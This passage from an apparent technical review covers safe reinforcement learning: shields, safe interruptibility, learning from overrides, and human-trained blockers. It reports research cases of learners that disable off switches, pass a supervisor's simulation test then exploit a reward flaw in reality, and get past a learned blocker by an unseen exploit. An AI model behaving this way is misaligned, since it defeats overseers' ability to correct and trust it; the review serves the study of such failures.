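The learner can also tell the shield how it plans to divide its risk, so that the shield doesn't need to assume anything. This is the approach of Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the learner has a budget b, which is the probability of a violation it may still cause. Along with its action, it proposes a budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if

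p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … ≤ b,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the next states. Each new budget must also be at least as large as the lowest risk achievable from that state, because otherwise the learner might be unable to stay within it.

Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the action leads to one of two equally likely states. The learner can propose a budget of 0.2 for the first state and 0 for the second, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. It may then take a 20% risk in the first state and none in the second. It could also propose 0.1 for each. If the lowest achievable risk in the second state were 0.04, the learner would have to give that state at least that much, which would leave at most 0.16 for the first.

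In the coin toss, the learner starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to divide it before the toss. It can give 1 to either room and 0 to the other, but it can't give 1 to both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the shield can therefore permit every safe policy and block every unsafe one. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that use only what has happened so far and the current choice.

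The learner must now also divide the budget well, because a bad division can rule out the best policy. In the experiments, a fixed rule divided the budget instead, giving every next state the same margin above its lowest achievable risk. In the coin toss, this rule would give each room a budget of 0.5, so the learner could use the fatal exit at most half the time in each room. It could not use that exit every time in one room, even if it never used it in the other. The version in the experiments is therefore still safe, but it doesn't permit every safe policy.

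"Robust" means that the method also works when the probabilities are uncertain. The model gives each probability a range, and the shield checks the budget against the worst values in these ranges. If the probability of the first state is between 0.4 and 0.6, the proposal of 0.2 and 0 could use 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is more than the budget allows, so the shield rejects it. The learner can give the first state at most about 0.167, even if the true probability is 0.5.

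### Guarantees from samples

The ranges can come from data. For each action in each state, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues count how often each outcome occurs, then use the standard Clopper–Pearson formula to calculate a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. The model is correct only if every range contains the true probability, so 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 uncertain probabilities requires 99.995% confidence in each range.

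This takes a lot of data. If an action has led to no crashes in 100 trials, the range for its crash probability at that confidence still extends to 10%. After 10,000 trials without a crash, the upper end falls to about 0.1%.

With at least 95% confidence, the true probabilities lie within the ranges. If they do, every policy the shield permits keeps the risk of a violation below the limit. There is up to a 5% chance that the data are misleading and the guarantee does not hold. Counting also can't rule out an outcome that hasn't been observed, so the method needs either a list of each action's possible outcomes or a minimum probability for any outcome that exists. If engineers set this minimum at 1% and an accident occurs once in 1,000 trials, the model may leave the accident out.

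A simpler option is a point estimate, which uses the observed frequencies as the probabilities. An action with a 2% risk of a crash has a 13% chance of causing none in 100 trials, and the estimate would then put its risk at zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields that use ranges with shields that use point estimates on two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pac-Man. The shields with ranges met the safety requirement wherever there were enough data to build one, while those with point estimates often earned more reward but often violated the requirement when samples were few or moderate.

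With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement, as in the version of Pac-Man with slippery movement. As the data grew, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield that used the true model. The measured success rates are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and a policy with a 5% risk of violation per episode would complete all 15 without one 46% of the time. The theorem is the main evidence that the robust shields are safe, while the experiments are more useful for showing that point estimates can fail.

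### Safety during data collection

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected their data in a simulator, where they could sample every action in every state, including the fatal ones. Their safety model of Pac-Man has 4,624 states, so sampling a single action 10,000 times in each state would take about 46 million trials. This carries no risk in an accurate simulator, but a team with only the real machine would need another way to keep it safe while collecting the data.

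In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026), the mentor is an existing policy. The learner trains on a fixed set of records from that policy and never acts during training. The program uses the records to estimate a range for the probability of each outcome, computes a shield from the worst cases within those ranges, and then searches for a better policy among the actions that the shield permits. Where the records contain too few examples of an action, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability of taking it, as long as the shield allows this. On four benchmarks, the shield usually prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

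The existing policy acts as a mentor, and the method assumes that it is safe. As in Kosoy's theorem, a mentor who never takes an action provides no evidence about it. If the action could conceivably lead to an unsafe state, its range stays almost as wide as possible, and the shield blocks it. Galesloot and colleagues also use a simpler formula for the ranges, which needs more data. In a model with 1,000 uncertain probabilities, it gives a margin of about 23 percentage points after 100 trials and 2.3 points after 10,000, even if no crash ever occurred. Like a delta-shield, their shield doesn't count risks the learner has already taken, so its threshold applies from each state onward and doesn't limit the risk of the whole run.

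A learner without a simulator, a mentor or a model can discover dangers only by encountering them. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build a model from the learner's experience during training. Their program arranges all recorded sequences of actions and results into a tree, then merges points that were followed by similar results. An ordinary shield uses the merged tree as its model. If turning left caused a crash at one point, the shield also blocks left turns at every point merged with it, even where the learner has never tried turning left.

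The standard algorithm merges two points unless the data contradict the merger, which often made safe actions look dangerous when there was little data. Waga and colleagues require a long matching sequence before they merge, and their shield allows any action it has no information about. Their approach led to significantly fewer violations during training than either an unshielded learner or an earlier method that needs no model. The shield can't prevent the first violation of each kind, so it suits a robot that can survive bumping into a wall better than one that works near people.

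In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) give their program a list of the possible outcomes of every action but not the probabilities, which it estimates while the learner trains. It recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. If an action's risk is estimated at between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it. When no action meets the threshold, the shield permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

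In most of the five simulated environments, learners with the default robust shield had about as many violations during training as learners whose shield used the true probabilities. In one environment, the learner earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. The final policy crashed in 3.9% of episodes with the adaptive shield and in 99.2% without a shield. The adaptive shield's caution reduced the policy's reward to 8.3, compared with 19.9 with a shield based on the true probabilities.

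A robust shield was not always the safer choice. In a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance, the final policy had an 8.3% risk of a violation, above the 5% threshold. The learner had found a mediocre route early, and the data it gathered narrowed the ranges for that route. Other routes might have been safer, but their ranges were still wide, so the shield kept the learner on the first one. An optimistic shield would have let it try the others.

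The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In another environment, the learner chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let it take the dangerous road, and the final policy had a 40.1% risk of a violation, the same as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, the risk was zero.

The learner is least protected while the program gathers its data. For the first 1,000 episodes, the shield has no observations and relies on the list of outcomes and the designers' initial guesses. Throughout training, the learner also takes a random action on 5% of steps. Brorholt and colleagues let these actions bypass the shield because a robust shield treats a poorly measured action much like a dangerous one. When they limited random actions to those the shield permitted, the learner stopped trying new actions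 once the shield had approved one route, and in two environments it missed better routes.

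## Analyses of what learners learn when they are overridden

An override stops the learner's current action, but it also changes the experience the learner trains on, which can teach it the wrong behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot earns 0. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, the expected reward for carrying falls to 0.5, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors. A robot that could reach its own off button would have a similar reason to disable the button.

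### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong want a learner that learns as if nobody will ever override it again. In their model, pressing a button makes the learner switch to a fixed fallback policy, such as stopping or stepping away from a cliff. A learner is "safely interruptible" if, despite being overridden, its own policy approaches the policy that would be best if there were no overrides.

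Whether a learner has this property can depend on a single term in its learning rule. Suppose action a leads from state s to state s′ with reward r. Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa both move their estimate of Q(s, a) toward a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

If a mentor picks a poor next action, Sarsa counts its low value against the action that led there. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the mentor prevented it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses a next action drawn from the learner's own policy, whatever the mentor did.

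Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the learner can get a reward of 0.9 and stay, or get 1 and move to the second state. There it can get 1 again, but an override would force an action that gives 0. Without overrides, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If overrides happen at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where no override can happen.

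The proofs require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, so the button must sometimes fail during learning. Under one allowed schedule, it fails with probability 1/ln t at step t, which is still about 7% at step one million. A smaller numerator would make failures rarer, but they could never stop completely. The proofs also assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover catastrophes it can't recover from. Safe interruptibility prevents a bias in what the learner learns, but it doesn't protect anyone from a fatal action during training.

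A learner that ignores overrides won't prepare for them. If someone switches a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should ideally put down what it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that getting a learner to do this may require a completely different solution.

### The chosen action and the executed action

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating the value of each action, could be safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, answer this with a more general model, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one function to the usual model:

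P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without overrides, this is just π(a|s). The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a mentor who inspects or simulates the policy before letting it act.

A learner playing the Atari game Road Runner got past a blocker, a classifier trained to imitate a person's decisions about which actions to block. A learner could reduce overrides in two ways. It could steer toward states where they are rarer, for example by hiding from the mentor or disabling an off switch. It could also change its policy to give the mentor less reason to step in now, for example by looking harmless under inspection. Langlois and Everitt show that the incentive to do either depends on what the algorithm optimises.

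| Objective | Example | Incentive to seek states with fewer overrides | Incentive to adjust the policy to avoid an override now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Policy evaluation with chosen actions | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Policy evaluation with executed actions | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

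Direct reward maximization compares whole policies by the total reward they actually receive, so a policy scores higher if it avoids overrides that would lower that total. Q-learning instead solves the Bellman optimality condition, in which an action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. P_A doesn't appear in this condition, so overrides don't change its solution.

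A learner that uses policy evaluation estimates the value of its current policy and then improves that policy. If the next action in the calculation is the one the learner would choose, the calculation again leaves out overrides. If the next action is the one actually executed, the learner takes future overrides into account but picks its current action as if nobody will replace it. This objective sometimes has no solution.

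### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork. Taking the long route earns a reward of 7. The short route leads to a yard, and crossing the yard earns a reward of 10, but half the time a mentor replaces "cross" with "stop", which ends the trip with a reward of 0. There is no discounting.

Q-learning values crossing at 10 and stopping at 0. It values the short route at 10, the value of the best action available in the yard, so the robot takes that route and earns 5 on average. Virtual Sarsa leads to the same choice. Empirical Sarsa values the short route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and takes the long one. A direct reward maximizer also takes the long route, because its average total is 7, compared with 5 for the short route.

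If the mentor stepped in at the fork instead, Empirical Sarsa would choose the short route too, because it ignores overrides of the current action. The direct maximizer would still choose the long one.

The result for Q-learning depends on the learner recording the executed action. If it instead recorded "cross" whenever it chose to cross, even when the mentor stopped it, it would average the two outcomes, value crossing at 5 and take the long route.

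The better route depends on why the mentor steps in. If the stops are arbitrary, or the mentor will soon leave, 10 is the right value for the short route. But suppose the mentor stops the robot when a forklift is coming that the robot can't detect. Then the robot has recorded only the crossings the mentor considered safe, and its estimate of 10 is too high for a robot working without the mentor. The formal model excludes this case because the mentor's decisions in the model depend only on the state and the learner's policy.

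### The experiments of Langlois and Everitt

Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms in a small environment with a flawed reward function. The learner chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting the flaw adds 1 to the reward in either place. When the learner enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner loses 3 points.

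All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the policy below. The average rewards follow from the payoffs, and the last row is an honest policy for comparison.

| Algorithm | Chosen place | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
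| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found a policy that passes the supervisor's test and then exploits the flaw in the reward function outside the test. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low rewards, because their open attempts to exploit the flaw show the supervisor that the reward function is wrong. This is a good argument if the supervisor catches the attempts, but the learner never stops trying, so a supervisor who misses one in a hundred will eventually let one through.

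Experiments in two grid worlds showed a drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, the learner could disable an off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small bonus, after which most of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite. In the model, a mentor's override and the whisky's effect are the same kind of event, since both replace the chosen action.

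A designer can separate the effects of overrides and drinking by choosing what the learner records. If the learner records the executed action after an override but the chosen action after drinking, Q-learning can leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky. The designer has to know in advance which changes the learner should ignore.

These environments were tiny, and the convergence proofs cover only learners that store a separate value for every state and action. The proofs also require the learner to observe every action being executed in every state. If a mentor always blocks an action, Q-learning never updates that action's value, so it stays at the initial value the designer chose.

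### Overrides as the only reward

Some methods deliberately train the learner to avoid overrides. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) make this the learner's whole objective. The learner receives a reward of −1 for the step before an override and 0 for every other step, with no reward for the task itself. They argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision sets a poor example, but the learner can still learn to avoid getting into that situation.

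The method assumes that the mentor tends to step in when the learner's action is bad. In the simulations, the mentor was a program with one policy for choosing its own actions and a separate value function for judging the learner's. When the mentor's action had a value more than δ higher than the learner's under this function, the mentor stepped in about 95% of the time, compared with about 5% otherwise.

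Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with HG-DAgger, which trains the learner to imitate the mentor's corrections. The scores below are for learners trained with the weakest mentors they tried, where 100 is a reference expert's score.

| Task | Mentor | RLIF | RLIF with overrides at random times | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robotic hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
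| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The learner became far better than its mentor, which pure imitation has little chance of achieving. The timing of the overrides clearly mattered, although the score of 75 for hopping suggests that something else also contributed to the improvement. When Luo and colleagues made the mentor's value function less accurate, the learner did worse. So a mentor that scored only 15 at hopping could still be a good judge of it. Many sports coaches can judge a skill better than they can perform it, but a person who has never seen the task done well may not be able to. Luo and colleagues also used a person's overrides to train a real robot arm.

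They prove that the learner's shortfall in value against the best policy is at most

min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_mentor) + δε/(1 − γ).

V* is the value of the best policy, V_ref is the value of the policy behind the mentor's judgement, and V_mentor is the value of the policy the mentor follows when it acts. ε measures how often the learner's action differs from the actions of these policies. For imitation, the first term is V* − V_mentor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100. If the three values are 95, 90 and 50, the first term is 5 for RLIF and 45 for imitation.

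The second term is the loss that comes from the mentor's leniency. If the mentor tolerates actions that are worse by up to 0.5 and the learner always differs from the mentor, this term is 50, half the total reward the learner could earn. Mistakes that are each too small to trigger an override can add up to a very poor policy.

RLIF also doesn't make training safe. The learner learns which actions lead to overrides only by taking them, and it relies on the mentor to step in before harm happens. Luo and colleagues leave the safety of this exploration to future work.

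### The lander that never lands

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (February 2026) showed how avoiding overrides can fail as an objective. They trained a simulated lunar lander under a rule that stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the lander's only objective was to avoid these stops. It learned to do so by keeping away from the ground, and therefore never landed.

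Their explanation describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a many-sided solid, and the expected number of overrides is a linear function on it. The policies with the fewest overrides therefore make up one face of the solid, which can be anything from a corner to a large side. This face contains only the best policy if the mentor stops every action except the best one, but it contains many policies, most of them useless, if the mentor stops only one bad action in one state.

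Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a mentor's interventions are by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies that minimize overrides. If the gap is 2 points, every such policy is within 2 points of the best one. If landing and hovering both minimize overrides, but landing is worth 200 points and hovering is worth nothing, the gap is at least 200, and a low override rate is almost no evidence that the learner can do the task.

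Most safety supervisors are supposed to step in only to prevent disasters, so they give the learner very little information about the task. More frequent corrections would teach the learner more but take more of the supervisor's time and attention.

### Choosing among policies that avoid overrides

Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, usually from imitating demonstrations. At each step the learner pays a cost of

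(probability of an override) + ω · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the divergence between its policy and the prior, and ω is a small weight. Avoiding overrides comes first, and the prior decides between policies that avoid them equally well.

Suppose the prior dives at the ground 50% of the time, lands softly 45% and hovers 5%, and the mentor stops every dive. Landing and hovering both avoid overrides. RLIF's underlying algorithm favours variety when rewards are equal, so in this simplified case it lands half the time and hovers half the time. With a small ω, RIFT keeps the prior's nine-to-one ratio of landing to hovering, so it lands about 90% of the time.

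Pronovost and colleagues prove that the ideal solution to this objective never causes more overrides than the prior, and causes fewer unless the prior already has the minimum, but this doesn't guarantee more landings. They also prove that no rule for picking one policy from the face is best for every task, so RIFT depends on a useful prior. A prior that had learned only to avoid overrides succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its performance.

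With a better prior, the results were strong. The table gives the share of successful landings in tests without a mentor.

| Mentor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 62–66% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| False alarm in 90% of otherwise good runs | 67% | 91% |
| False alarm in 99% of otherwise good runs | 59% | 61% |

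RIFT was most sensitive to false alarms, because each one ends the run before the learner can see what would have happened next. Its resistance to delay is encouraging, but these figures measure what the learner had learned by the end, and a stop that comes 32 steps late may not prevent a crash during training. Some of RIFT's landers still crashed into the ground when the rule covered only horizontal position.

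What the learner learns from an override also depends on how the software records the end of the interrupted run. If the learner expects 20 points of future reward and the discount factor γ is 0.99, an override with a penalty of 1 should give a target of −1 + 0.99 × 20 = 18.8. If the software records the stop as the natural end of the task, the target is −1, which is 19.8 points too low. Pronovost and colleagues found that this error alone taught the learner to avoid overrides, even with the penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed.

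All their mentors were programs, and each training run took 2.5 million steps. At 50 steps per second, a person mentoring one run would have to concentrate for about 14 hours.

### When the mentor leaves

If a mentor prevents every failure, the learner never experiences one. This does no harm while the mentor is present, but the learner may not be safe alone.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) measured this in six grid worlds where the learner could see only part of its surroundings. Some learners had a shield throughout, and others lost it after the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either suddenly or gradually. In the gradual version, the shield acted with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The average numbers of safety violations were:

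| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly removed, the learner had a violation in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. It remembered some good decisions but still had to learn which actions were unsafe. Removing the shield gradually worked much better, because the learner occasionally experienced the result of an unsafe action while the shield still prevented most of them. The number of violations during training was low partly because the shield was still present, so the 5 violations afterwards are better evidence that the learner had become safer. But the method works by letting some violations happen, and 27 is too many if each one destroys a robot.

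### Penalties for overridden actions

In the Snake experiments, penalizing the learner for each override, without exposing it to real failures, only partly prepared it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the timing of the penalty is the cause. A shield blocks moves that could lead to a collision several steps later, so the penalized action is further from the collision itself, and the learner may find it harder to work out what to avoid.

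Penalties look better when the shield stays on. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of recording an override in a simulated drone that had to hold its position:

- the chosen action, with the reward that followed;
- the chosen action, with that reward minus a penalty;
- the executed action, with its reward;
- both the penalized chosen action and the executed action.

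The second option gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides, averaged over five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Learners trained this way even earned more reward than learners trained without a shield. Recording the executed action lowered performance when the shield substituted a random safe action, but seemed to help when it substituted the safe action closest to the learner's choice.

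These results concern a different kind of mentor from the case for ignoring overrides, which is why the two appear to conflict. Recording the chosen action makes overrides part of the task, so even Q-learning has an incentive to avoid them. This incentive is useful with a correct shield that the learner can't disable, because the learner can avoid overrides only by proposing actions that the shield has found safe. A human mentor can look away or misjudge what the learner is doing, so a learner with the same incentive may also benefit from being harder to supervise.

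A penalty for being overridden also makes the mentor's false alarms more harmful to the learner's performance. In the two-route example, suppose crossing the yard earns a reward of 16. The mentor stops the robot half the time, so the short route earns 8 on average. A penalty of 4 per override lowers this to 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 4 = 6, and a learner that records its chosen actions switches to the long route, which earns 7. If the stops were unnecessary, the penalty has made the learner worse at its task without improving safety.

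A learner that isn't penalized for overrides may keep proposing the same dangerous action, and each proposal is another chance for the mentor to miss it. A mentor that catches 99% of these proposals will miss about ten in 1,000. If a penalty cut the number of proposals from 1,000 to 50, the expected number of misses would fall to 0.5. The penalty is easiest to justify when the mentor raises few false alarms and the learner can't affect whether the mentor notices a danger or can step in.

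## Simulations in which a person blocks or takes over

Experiments are needed to measure how often a human mentor misses a danger or raises a false alarm. Most use video games and driving simulators, where a miss hurts nobody. People can recognize many dangers that nobody has written into a model, but their time is expensive, so researchers have also looked for ways to have a program take over from the mentor after a few hours.

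### Filtering actions from outside the learner

In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) put a program between the learner and its environment. The learner receives a state and a reward and returns an action, and the program can change any of the three. The mentor doesn't need to know how the learner works, so researchers can replace the learner and keep the same program.

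In the example grid, reaching the goal earns 1 point and stepping into a lava pit loses 200. When the learner tries to step into a pit, the program withholds the move from the environment and gives the learner the same state again, with a reward of −200 or less. It also stores the move so that it can block it without the mentor next time. In a small grid, the mentor can leave once the program has stored every fatal move.

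The mentor needs only rough estimates of Q*(s, a). Suppose these estimates are never wrong by more than β, and the program blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. The program then never blocks the best action, because that action's estimate is at most β too low and any other estimate is at most β too high. Every action it permits has a true value within 4β of the best. In the lava grid, the mentor could be wrong by 49 points about every action and the program would still block every step into a pit, since all harmless actions have values between 0 and 1.

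Abel and colleagues state the 4β bound for the learner's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action at a time. Losses add up over successive actions, so with γ = 0.99, a learner that always picks an action worth 4β less than the best one can end up 400β behind.

They tested the filter on Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, and counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle exceeded a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected learner played almost as well as a protected one, but its total reward over the whole run was about five times worse. A program that read the paddle's speed did the blocking, so the experiment did not test a human blocker. For environments with too many states to list, they proposed training a blocker on a person's decisions.

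### Three Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this with real people, Saunders and Sastry themselves. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team chose one outcome in each game to treat as catastrophic.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the final blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | None |
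| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and the learner received a penalty. In Pong, the action "up" always replaced the blocked one, and in Space Invaders the learner's move went ahead without the shot.

The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions. The network gives each proposed action a score, and the blocker blocks actions that score above a threshold. A low threshold causes many false alarms but few misses, so the researchers advise starting low and raising it only until the learner can learn the game. The blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

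Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, learners in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other learners, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is good evidence that a blocker can learn a simple rule about a paddle's position.

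Road Runner had more varied dangers. With oversight, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, or from about 5,000 to 100 per million frames. That is a large improvement, but 100 deaths would still be too many if they were real.

### A blocker that failed late

An earlier blocker for Road Runner seemed to work for about the first 16 million frames of training, much longer than most tests would last. Deaths were rare during that period, but then rose almost to the rate without oversight. The game has a flaw that lets a player earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of Level 1. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the learner eventually found another way that looked unlike the blocker's training images. The blocker failed to stop it, and the extra points reinforced the behavior.

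The blocker's training images came from the learner's early play, before the learner's behaviour changed. If the blocker misses just one kind of dangerous action in a thousand, and that kind brings a high reward, the learner will come to choose it repeatedly. The usual test of a classifier, its accuracy on held-out examples from the same data, cannot detect this problem.

Labelling errors caused much of the blocker's poor performance. The first blocker had cut the average death rate by a factor of only 2.5, to 0.002 per frame. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and trained the blocker again, which cut the rate by a further factor of 20, to 0.0001. Because the correction is so quick, anyone training a blocker should probably make it before the first run. The researchers could wait until the blocker had failed because the deaths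 occurred only in a game.

### Penalties without blocking

For some learners, a human blocked catastrophic actions only during an initial period. After that, the learners could carry out these actions but were still penalized for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could gain in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than learners without oversight, but the rate never reached zero.

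The cause in Pong was forgetting. After the learner had mastered the game, the researchers measured how many catastrophes it still attempted per episode with the blocker there to stop it.

| How the learner picks its action | While still learning | With learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Only switching off learning lowered the rate of attempted catastrophes. Making the learner always take its most probable action did not, so random choices were not the main problem. A learner that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties, so its recent experience contains no examples of them, and further training can overwrite what it learned. The probability that its policy gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. At 0.012 attempts per episode, a learner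 without a blocker would cause about 12 catastrophes in every 1,000 episodes, so the blocker has to stay on permanently.

### The price of rare danger

Saunders and colleagues estimate the mentor's working time, C, with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the learner attempts, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

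0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The value of ρ was so low because an untrained learner attempts catastrophes all the time. After 200,000 frames the Pong learner had mostly stopped, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with a learner that was already this careful would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days.

That is 111 days of round-the-clock labelling, or 333 eight-hour working days, to teach a program to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen. The person has to watch all the safe observations because any of them might have been dangerous, yet nearly all of the labels are "safe" and add little to the blocker's training. As the learner's behaviour improves, the person has to watch for longer to find each useful example. A learner that needs less experience to improve can make the problem worse, because it may stop attempting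 catastrophic actions before the blocker has enough examples of them.

Similarly, in Space Invaders, after a person blocked the learner from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier for many episodes, so the blocker got no examples involving the other two. The researchers estimated that waiting for those examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the player in the centre or on the right. This is easy in a game but may be impossible with a real machine.

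In Montezuma's Revenge, a harder Atari game, the agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge they could fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have had to watch continuously for two and a half years.

The 120 examples were enough only because the rule was so simple. Even a blocker that recognized 120 out of 120 new catastrophes could have a true miss rate of about 2.5%. One proposed remedy is to have a learner seek out catastrophes in simulation, which lowers ρ. Another is to call the person only when the learner comes near a danger or an unfamiliar state, but then the program that decides when to call must never miss a new danger either.

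The researchers also deliberately chose three catastrophes that could be avoided at the last moment. In Pong, the person only had to notice that the paddle was about to enter the zone and move it up. Preventing the loss of a point is harder because it takes skill at the game, and the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The results therefore apply best to dangers that a person can see coming and has time to stop. They are weak evidence about a fast car, which may need to brake long before the danger is obvious.

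### Driving with a person at the wheel

In simulated driving, the mentor has to act in real time and do more than refuse an action. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a learner called HACO in the driving simulator MetaDrive. A person kept their hands on a steering wheel, pressed a paddle to take over, and drove until the danger had passed. The simulator generated 50 road scenes for training and another 50 for testing, with traffic, cones and warning triangles. Each collision counted as one safety violation.

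The learner received no reward for driving. It learned to value the person's actions above the ones they replaced, and it paid a cost at the start of each takeover:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the learner's action and the person's).

An action here is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the learner's action and the person's point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. People react late, so a learner may already be braking when the person takes over to brake, and the cost is then almost 0.

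The learner's incentives depended on whether takeovers were penalized and on the exact form of the penalty. Without a penalty, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road, where the person would always take over. With a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, it never left the starting point. Both learners had a success rate of zero when driving alone. Another learner, whose mentor took over less often but for longer, reached its destination in only 40% of tests.

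Training the full version took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person drove for 8,316 of them. There were about 30 violations during training, and afterwards the learner reached its destination in 83% of tests without a mentor. The most successful ordinary algorithm in the comparison reached 82%, but it had about 2,768 violations in a million steps. Li and colleagues ran the main experiment three times, with one person supervising each run. The learner also drove rather slowly, which they attribute to people's habit of slowing down to get a car out of trouble.

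### Proxy Value Propagation

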